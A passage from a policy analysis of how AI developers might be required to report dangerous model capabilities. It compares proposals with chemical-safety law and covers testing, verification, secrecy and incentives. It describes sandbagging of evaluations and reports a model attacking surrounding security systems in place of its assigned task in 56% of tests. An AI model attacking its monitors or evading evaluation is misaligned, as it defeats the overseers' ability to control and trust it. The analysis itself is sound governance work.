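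That last objection is much weaker when a company is already covered because of its spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that such a company could report at regular intervals whether it has discovered major new capabilities in anything it is training, storing or using, and report major decisions in between. Nobody would then have to decide whether an updated model counts as a new one.

A company-wide spending total is also harder to avoid by splitting up the work, much like the site totals in British chemical rules. Dozens of small AI models, each trained with little compute, can work together on one task, and a spending total would include them all. Companies might instead divide their spending between subsidiaries, but Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that banking and labour law already have tests for common control.

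Their sample text can end coverage too early, a problem chemical law mostly avoids. A company that spends $1.2 billion in 2026 and $0.9 billion in each of the next two years drops out of coverage in 2028, though it may still have the model it trained in 2026. A chemical site, by contrast, must be declared for three years after its last large output. AI coverage should probably last as long as the developer keeps the weights, just as a laboratory stays registered for select agents as long as it keeps its vials.

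The more serious objection is that a spending threshold misses dangerous models from smaller developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this and say they have no very good answer if such models become widespread. They also cautiously allow that the law might apply to any developer whose model has a clearly demonstrated dangerous capability.

### An incident as a weakened claim

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes basing what a developer must report on its own safety argument. Before releasing an advanced model, the developer would write a "national security case" that sets out claims about why the model is safe enough, with evidence for each. An incident would be "any event which weakens a claim" in that case, and the developer would have 24 hours after discovering one to tell a government agency.

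Suppose the case claims that the model cannot meaningfully help someone without cyber expertise to intercept communications in critical infrastructure. If the developer then discovers a user getting the model's help with such an attack on an electricity substation, it must report the discovery even if the attack fails. Ortega considers this easier to apply than asking whether an event "could plausibly lead to" harm, because staff can compare the event with a written claim.

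The definition could also cover capability findings. If a new test after release shows that novices do much better with the model than the case claimed, the result weakens that claim even if nobody has misused the model. But Ortega's proposal applies only to publicly released models, so it would not have required a report on Astra in early August. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write similar cases for internal use.

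Developers would have a reason to make as few claims as possible. Ortega suggests that the agency could review each case and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. But a broad claim would bring back the judgement the definition was meant to avoid. The paper also leaves open how much evidence it takes to "weaken" a claim. Taken literally, the word would cover even a slightly disappointing test result.

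Numerical claims in safety cases would make it clearer which results must be reported. OpenAI says Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to get round the cyber safeguards. If a safety case set a minimum of 90% on those tests, a later result of 85% would clearly be reportable and one of 91% would not.

### One threshold for coverage and another for notice

The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a low threshold for declarations and a higher one for inspections. An AI law could similarly use an easily counted fact to determine which developers it covers, and evidence about a capability to determine when they must send an urgent notice. The numbers in this example are only illustrative and come from measures already described.

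| | Coverage | Urgent notice |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | $1 billion a year in AI research spending, or any model above 10²⁵ operations | A test result that shows a listed ability, or a failure to rule one out |
| Who classifies | The developer, from its accounts and computing records | The developer, against abilities the authority has defined |
| When | 60 days before each year, with five days' notice of unplanned training | Within seven days |
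| Contents | Planned training, computing sites and a contact | The result, the tools and time testers used, and current safeguards |

Both chemical thresholds are set in tonnes produced, so a manager whose plant makes 6 tonnes can see how close it is to 10. But a developer can't tell from a model's compute how close the model is to a dangerous ability. The law would therefore need to set a deadline for testing, perhaps before anyone outside the testing team uses the model.

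By that date, the developer would have to record each listed ability as present, ruled out or not ruled out. Only "ruled out" would avoid an urgent notice, and a developer that had run no tests could not honestly choose it. The 2026 research policy suggests a workable standard, under which an ability counts as ruled out if relevant experts would consider it technically possible but highly unlikely.

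"Ruled out" would be a negative attestation, so the developer should sign it and state how it tested the model. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* similarly recommends that developers publish results as lower bounds, with the test conditions. Ortega's definition could then cover later discoveries, with the seven days starting again if new evidence weakened a conclusion of "ruled out".

The main risk is too many notices, because biological abilities are so hard to test that developers may be unable to rule them out for most advanced models. The authority could limit the number of notices by requiring one per ability and model, and another only if the evidence changed materially.

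### GPT-6 Astra under this rule

OpenAI would be covered because of its spending. By early November 2025 it would have declared the training it planned for 2026, without predicting what the resulting models could do.

The urgent notice would have depended on what OpenAI knew in August. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on 6 August, the night before the announcement, that it could not rule out the Critical level. It based this conclusion on a few days of preliminary tests and on expert assessments. If that conclusion was enough to trigger the notice, it would have been due by 13 August, three weeks before release. If only a positive finding counted, and OpenAI reached one on 1 September, the deadline would have been 8 September, five days after release.

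According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced its conclusion the next day and gave the news first to a reporter. It did not need a law to speak that quickly, but a legal duty would also have required it to disclose the test results and conditions, and would have applied equally to companies that preferred to say nothing.

The result also depends on the level the authority sets. OpenAI defines the Critical level and can change it. If the law had set a level closer to OpenAI's High, officials would have received notices about OpenAI's models from February onwards. They would have had more warning, but the notice about Astra would have been one of several.

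If the rule were set at the Critical level, it would have given no warning of the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI says that Astra, the first model it rated Critical, was not involved, so by OpenAI's own assessment the agents that broke in were using less capable models.

Ability also differs from propensity, a model's tendency to use an ability harmfully. After the break-in, OpenAI tested whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a difficult hacking task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests without its normal safeguards, while Astra, the more capable model, never did. To learn about both ability and propensity, the authority would have to list dangerous tendencies as well as dangerous abilities.

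### A small biological model

A hypothetical university group trains a model with 1 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of genetic data. By the usual approximation, this takes 3 × 10²¹ operations, less than 1/3,000 of the coverage threshold. The group spends far less than $1 billion. It would owe no urgent notice even if it found in its own tests that the model had a listed ability.

Restoring Biden's threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences would not change this, although Pannu and colleagues note that some genomic models already exceed it. They add that European law excludes models used only for scientific research. When they wrote, nobody had published an independent biosecurity assessment of any model trained on biological sequences or structures. The 2026 US research policy would not necessarily fill the gap either, because it mostly does not cover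 purely computational work.

Lowering the threshold to 10²¹ would cover the group, but also many harmless academic projects. The type of training data might be a better trigger. According to Pannu and colleagues, progress is limited by a shortage of functional data, which describe what biological sequences do. A law could require a short declaration from anyone who trains a model of any size on functional data about viruses that infect people. The group would know whether it had used such data, just as a laboratory knows whether it holds plague bacteria. The definition of the data covered would still need regular revision, and someone could privately train a model on such data after its weights were made public.

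Combinations of models would be harder to cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a powerful model that can work independently but lacks dangerous biological knowledge, and a much weaker model that has some. Together they could pose a risk that neither poses alone. If the models belonged to different developers, each developer could truthfully report that it had ruled out the listed ability in its own model.

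## Checking, secrecy and the incentive to report

A developer that records an ability as "ruled out" may have tested carelessly, tested well and missed something, or lied. Officials therefore need a way to check what developers tell them, and must keep the dangerous details from spreading. The law should also avoid punishing developers for looking for dangerous abilities, and must specify what happens after a report arrives.

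For almost fifty years, US chemical safety law has imposed a reporting duty that begins when a company learns something, which none of the four older regimes mainly relies on. Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 covers any company that obtains information which "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. The company must immediately tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), even if the chemical has never hurt anyone. A study in which rats developed tumours can be enough. According to EPA's *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment*, the agency received 25,222 initial notices between January 1977 and mid-December 2025.

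### Inspecting something that a company can copy and change

A sample that OPCW inspectors take from a pipe at the dye company will give the same result whoever tests it, but an AI model is easier to disguise. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists ways for a company to "sandbag" a test, which means making its model look less dangerous than it is. The company could make little effort to draw out an ability, or give outside testers a weaker version or one it had trained to refuse dangerous requests. It could also skip a test or leave out the result. The paper treats as an open question how developers can prove that the model they release is the one that testers saw.

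Hashes, which software engineers already use, could help an evaluator check that a released model is the one it tested. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing a single weight in the file changes the code. The evaluator could record the hash during testing and compute it again on the developer's servers after release. It would need to compute the second hash itself, because a dishonest developer could repeat the old one. A hash of the weights also doesn't cover the rest of the system, including its safeguards, so it might not distinguish Fable 5 from the less protected Mythos 5.

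Evaluators need access to the model without its filters, and to logs of the developer's own tests. From the logs, an auditor could see how many times the testers tried before giving up. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that developers should also state and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations. A developer that rules out a capability might be assuming, for instance, that attackers have no better tools than its testers had. If better tools appear, the auditor can reopen the findings that relied on that assumption.

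Random audits of negative findings would have far fewer findings to draw from than those in the 2026 research policy. Suppose five developers each test three models a year for four abilities and report all 60 results as "ruled out", but three are wrong. An auditor who rechecks a random quarter of the results has a 59% chance of picking at least one wrong one. The auditor must then use a method that can detect the ability the developer missed, since repeating the same test would usually repeat the mistake. With so few findings, it would be better to recheck every finding about the most dangerous abilities and sample the rest.

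Some findings are hard for anyone to check. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* points out that verifying a capability can itself be a crime, for example if the only way to prove that a model has designed a controlled substance is to make it.

### Who would do the testing

CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, and the UK's AI Security Institute both test models by agreement with developers. In 2023 the British government announced an initial £100 million for the taskforce that became the institute. The draft Great American AI Act implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a think-tank commentary on OpenAI's proposals for federal law.

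Khan counts roughly five frontier developers, so that would be $20 million for each if CAISI did nothing else. She doesn't expect computing power to be the main constraint, because running tests costs much less than training a model. CAISI would have more trouble paying for experts the industry also wants and for computers that can handle classified data. It would probably have to hire people from the laboratories it evaluates, and OpenAI's proposals contain no specific rules on conflicts of interest.

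Under proposals OpenAI published in June 2026, CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release, once it had enough staff and expertise. It could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

EPA's record suggests that missed deadlines could be common. Companies must notify EPA before they make a new chemical, and the agency has 90 days to assess the risk. In 2023 GAO reported that EPA typically met this deadline less than 10% of the time. A chemical company has to wait for the late decision, but under OpenAI's proposal, most models could be released before CAISI finished evaluating them if it were equally slow. CAISI would have far fewer products to assess, which should help it meet its deadlines. Khan suggests giving it a limited extension when it is late.

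The FRONTIER Act would use licensed private evaluators instead, but Khan says hardly any qualified auditors exist yet. She thinks government testers might be quicker to set up for so few companies, and more independent, because private auditors depend on developers for their fees. A law would also need to provide a way to settle disputes between evaluators and developers about how serious a finding is.

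### Keeping the report secret

A report on a model's hacking ability may reveal how the company built the model, which is a trade secret, or how a tester got it to write an attack, which could help a criminal. It may also reveal that the company's safeguards are poor, which is embarrassing but not a good reason for secrecy.

Companies tend to claim secrecy widely if the law lets them. In 2009 GAO told Congress that about 95% of the notices on new chemicals contained some information that the company called confidential, and that the law limited what EPA could tell the public. *Toxic Substances*, a history by former EPA officials (Auer, Kover and colleagues, 2016), reports that even state governments could not see this information. EPA partly solved the problem by publishing generic chemical names, and ranges instead of exact figures. An AI authority could similarly announce that a model has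 reached a listed level of cyber ability without describing the technique that revealed it.

EPA also made companies justify their claims of secrecy. In 1991 it invited them to submit studies that they should have reported earlier. Under EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991), a company that wanted confidentiality had to answer questions to support each claim and submit a second copy for the public with the confidential information removed. If it made no claim when it submitted a study, it lost the right to make one later. Khan recommends something similar for AI, with a full version for the regulator and someone to rule on disputed redactions.

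Restricting who receives a report keeps more of its details secret. Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers could report dual-use abilities to only some government agencies, and that companies should receive safety information from their competitors only if they contribute their own. Under their proposal, competitors would not see training methods. But a report can also reach too few people to warn those who maintain vulnerable software. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* warns that someone who finds a dangerous ability and has no trusted place to report it may publish it too early.

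A central file on what every advanced model can do would also attract spies, who could use it to learn which weights were most worth stealing. Officials could leave the most sensitive details at the company and read them there, much as OPCW inspectors read some documents on site under managed access. The law would then need to require the company to preserve those records.

Public-records law could also make a developer's report public. Anyone can request US federal records under the Freedom of Information Act, whose exemptions include classified information and confidential commercial information. A finding about a model's abilities might not clearly fit either exemption. Congress avoided this uncertainty for select agents by barring the release of registration records that would identify who holds which agent. California's SB 53 exempts developers' reports from the state's public-records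 law.

### How a duty to report could discourage testing

The argument that a reporting duty rewards ignorance has five premises:

1. A developer can't know what its model can do without testing it.
2. Testing costs money, and the developer decides how much of it to do.
3. The developer must report what it learns, but owes no report on what it has not learned.
4. Reporting a danger can lead to delay, restrictions or lawsuits.
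5. Ignorance has no comparable cost.

If all five are true, the duty makes test results less valuable to the developer, so some developers will test less.

*Declare and Justify* supports the claim about testing, and adds that developers sometimes don't know what a model can do even after they have tested it. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, worked out the rest of the argument mathematically for consumer products. In their basic model, firms are not liable for harm, and each firm can pay a cost *k* to learn how much harm, *h*, its product is likely to do. If it must disclose what it learns, it will pay only when

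k ≤ E[π(h)] − π(E[h])

Here π(h) is the firm's profit when customers know the harm h, and E is the average over all possible levels of harm. The right-hand side is the average profit from testing and telling customers the truth, minus the profit when customers assume average harm because nobody tested.

If disclosure is voluntary, a firm publishes good test results and hides bad ones. Customers grow suspicious of a firm that publishes nothing, but they can't tell whether it is hiding a bad result or never tested. Testing is therefore worth more to the firm than it would be if disclosure were mandatory, and more firms do it.

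The same thing can happen with an AI model. Suppose a test costs $1 million and the developer can use what it learns to earn an extra $4 million. There is a 20% chance that the test reveals a dangerous ability, and reporting that ability would delay the release at a cost of $30 million. The expected cost of delay is $6 million, so the developer would lose $3 million on average by running the test. If it could keep the result to itself, it would gain $3 million.

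Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Voluntary disclosure can be better because firms test more and consumers hear about good results more often. That advantage is much less useful to an AI authority, which mainly needs to hear about bad results. A developer that can choose whether to report might keep a dangerous result secret, although it might also fix the problem privately.

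The argument is also weaker for abilities that customers pay for. Companies will keep measuring how well their models write code and find software flaws, whatever the law makes them report. Tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon have little commercial value, so a reporting duty is more likely to discourage them.

Experience under US chemical law only partly fits the theory. In 2005 GAO found that companies generally did not test new chemicals voluntarily before notifying EPA, and in 2009 it reported that 85% of the notices contained no health or safety test data. But toxicity tests are expensive, and companies might have tested just as little without a duty to report results. Companies with the money to run tests have also kept reporting bad results. EPA expects about 552 substantial-risk notices a year from only 35 companies, and says nearly all reporting comes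 from large and medium-sized firms.

### Making ignorance less attractive

The most direct response is to require testing. Polinsky and Shavell accept that a disclosure duty would not discourage testing if the government could regulate testing perfectly. In the example above, the developer would run the test if skipping it carried a 50% chance of a $10 million fine, because the expected fine of $5 million is more than the $3 million it would lose by testing.

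The government can't regulate testing perfectly, however, and companies may run only the tests it names. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of US bicycle rules, which require manufacturers to test the brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one. Similarly, if an AI law named one hacking test, companies might run only that test.

A power to order tests can also go largely unused. Before EPA could make a company test a chemical further, it had to demonstrate certain risks, which is difficult without test data. GAO found that by 1991, 15 years after Congress passed the act, EPA had received test results on only 22 chemicals. An AI law should therefore require every covered developer to test from the start, without officials first having to show that a particular model is dangerous.

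Requiring someone to sign negative findings makes ignorance riskier because that person has to vouch for what the company checked. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that required records can change how companies behave if outsiders examine the records. Without such a requirement, companies have a reason to write little down, and common legal advice warns them against documenting dangers. This argument is plausible, but it is based on incentives rather than measurements of what companies do.

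Paperwork can also hide a problem. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) cite research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, despite formal compliance. They still favour thorough records, partly because judges, lawyers and insurers told other researchers that good records can reduce a company's liability. That would give developers a selfish reason to keep them, though the claim rests on professional opinion.

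Better evidence supports leniency for companies that come forward. Before the 1991 programme, companies told EPA that very high penalties discouraged them from searching their old studies. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but EPA offered to charge $15,000 for each study of effects in humans that was reported late and $6,000 for any other, up to $1 million per company. A company with only animal studies therefore paid nothing more after its 167th. EPA also warned that it would pursue companies that stayed out. By 1996, 123 companies had settled.

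EPA's *TSCA Enforcement Environmental Results* describes a similar response to a different rule, on notices for chemical exports. After a case against HP, EPA changed its penalty policy so it could punish more violations of the rule. The chemical manufacturers' association then asked for a coordinated effort, and companies disclosed more than 10,000 violations.

In both cases, companies came forward when they faced a real threat and had a way to settle. But they were searching records they already had, so neither case shows that leniency would persuade an AI developer to run a new test.

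Employees can reveal what a company hides. In 2024 *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* noted that staff and contracted evaluators at AI companies had no whistleblower protection, and that many had signed non-disclosure agreements. SB 53 has since introduced some protection in California, but it has been in force for less than a year, so there is little evidence of how well it works. Khan thinks Congress could easily copy existing whistleblower laws, provided it defines terms such as "severe risk" clearly enough for employees to know what the law protects.

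An employee can't disclose the result of a test that nobody ran. If leaks become more likely, a nervous manager may prefer to know less. Whistleblower protection therefore works best alongside a duty to test, because an employee can then report that the company skipped a required test.

### What happens after a report

The regimes differ in what officials can do with a report, and also in what happens if they do nothing.

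| Report | What officials can do | If they do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Select agent registration | Inspect, approve or refuse | The laboratory may not hold the agent |
| Proposal for potential DGOF research | Review it and recommend changes | The project waits for federal money |
| Schedule 2 chemical declaration | Inspect the larger sites | The plant carries on |
| Encryption classification request | Classify the product or object | The company may export after 30 days |
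| Notice of a new chemical | Restrict it or ask for more information | Production waits |
| Substantial-risk notice on a chemical | Screen it and refer it to other offices | The company carries on |
| SB 53 internal-use summary | Review it, with no power to stop a release | The developer carries on |
| CAISI evaluation, as OpenAI proposes | Recommend changes | The developer may release the model |

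Some people think a notice is useless if officials have no power to act on it, and chemical law offers good examples. In 1991 GAO found that EPA had neither regulated chemicals it had found to be harmful nor warned the public about them. Fifteen years later, GAO reported that EPA had banned or limited only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals since 1976. EPA officials blamed legal standards so high that they discouraged the agency from trying. EPA still screens substantial-risk notices only briefly, and estimates that its staff spend about seven hours on each.

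But notices can have an effect even if officials never issue an order. In the late 1990s they drew EPA's attention to PFOS, a chemical in stain repellents that had serious effects in animal tests. Auer and colleagues recount that the US manufacturer voluntarily stopped making it after talks with the agency, and that EPA then restricted about 270 related chemicals. Other companies have told EPA that they warned workers, changed labels or stopped production because of results they had reported. But the PFOS warning came late, when the chemical was already in people and wildlife around the world.

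Others worry that automatic penalties would deter people from reporting. If reporting a listed ability always blocked a model indefinitely, the developers who tested most thoroughly would lose the most. The chemical companies' complaint in 1991 supports this view, as does the fear of consequences that select agent laboratories described to the HHS inspector general. Both pieces of evidence rely on what regulated organisations said about themselves.

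AI companies disagree about how much power officials should have. OpenAI would rely on published findings and on liability for severe harm. According to Khan, Anthropic's June 2026 framework would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that fails its tests. Khan thinks OpenAI's approach is workable for most purposes but weakest for catastrophes, because a lawsuit can't undo one.

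A short, fixed pause after an urgent notice would partly address each concern, because officials would have time to look at the evidence and the developer would know the cost in advance. If the delay in the earlier example cost $5 million instead of $30 million, the expected cost would fall to $1 million and the developer would gain $2 million on average from testing. Officials would still need the power to extend the pause for serious dangers, with written reasons, and developers would still worry about an extension. The heaviest fines could then fall on companies that failed to test or report.

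### Developers abroad and published weights

A country can require reports from foreign developers that want to sell there, and the EU's AI Act covers models on the European market wherever their developers are based. Requiring reports from a foreign laboratory that keeps a model for its own use is much harder. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this problem for chemicals by making each member state collect declarations from its own industry, but no treaty does the same for AI models.

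OpenAI proposes that federal agencies stop using frontier models that have not had a recognised safety evaluation. Khan considers this one of the more enforceable ideas in the blueprint, because the government controls what it buys. The rule would give a foreign developer a reason to submit its model for evaluation, but only if the developer wanted to sell to the US government. Even then, US officials could not inspect the developer's servers or question its staff without help from the foreign government.

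When a model's weights are openly released, an evaluator can download and test it without the developer's cooperation, even if the developer is abroad. But nobody can recall the copies. The developer also can't see how people use them, so incident reporting would largely miss such models, as Khan notes. Users can also retrain a model to stop it refusing dangerous requests, so a test before release should include a version that the testers have retrained in this way.

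Notice seven days after a dangerous finding may be soon enough for a model on the company's own servers, because the company can still switch it off. If the company plans to publish the weights, officials need notice well before publication. Notice at the time of publication was reasonable for encryption source code, which people abroad could already get, but for a model with a new and dangerous ability it would come too late for officials to stop the model's spread.

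Someone may also discover a dangerous capability only after a model's release. If a hobbyist retrains a published model and finds that it can now help with serious attacks, she will probably fall below every reporting threshold, and the original developer may never hear about it. An authority could accept voluntary reports from people like her, but it could do little except warn those at risk, because the weights would already be public.
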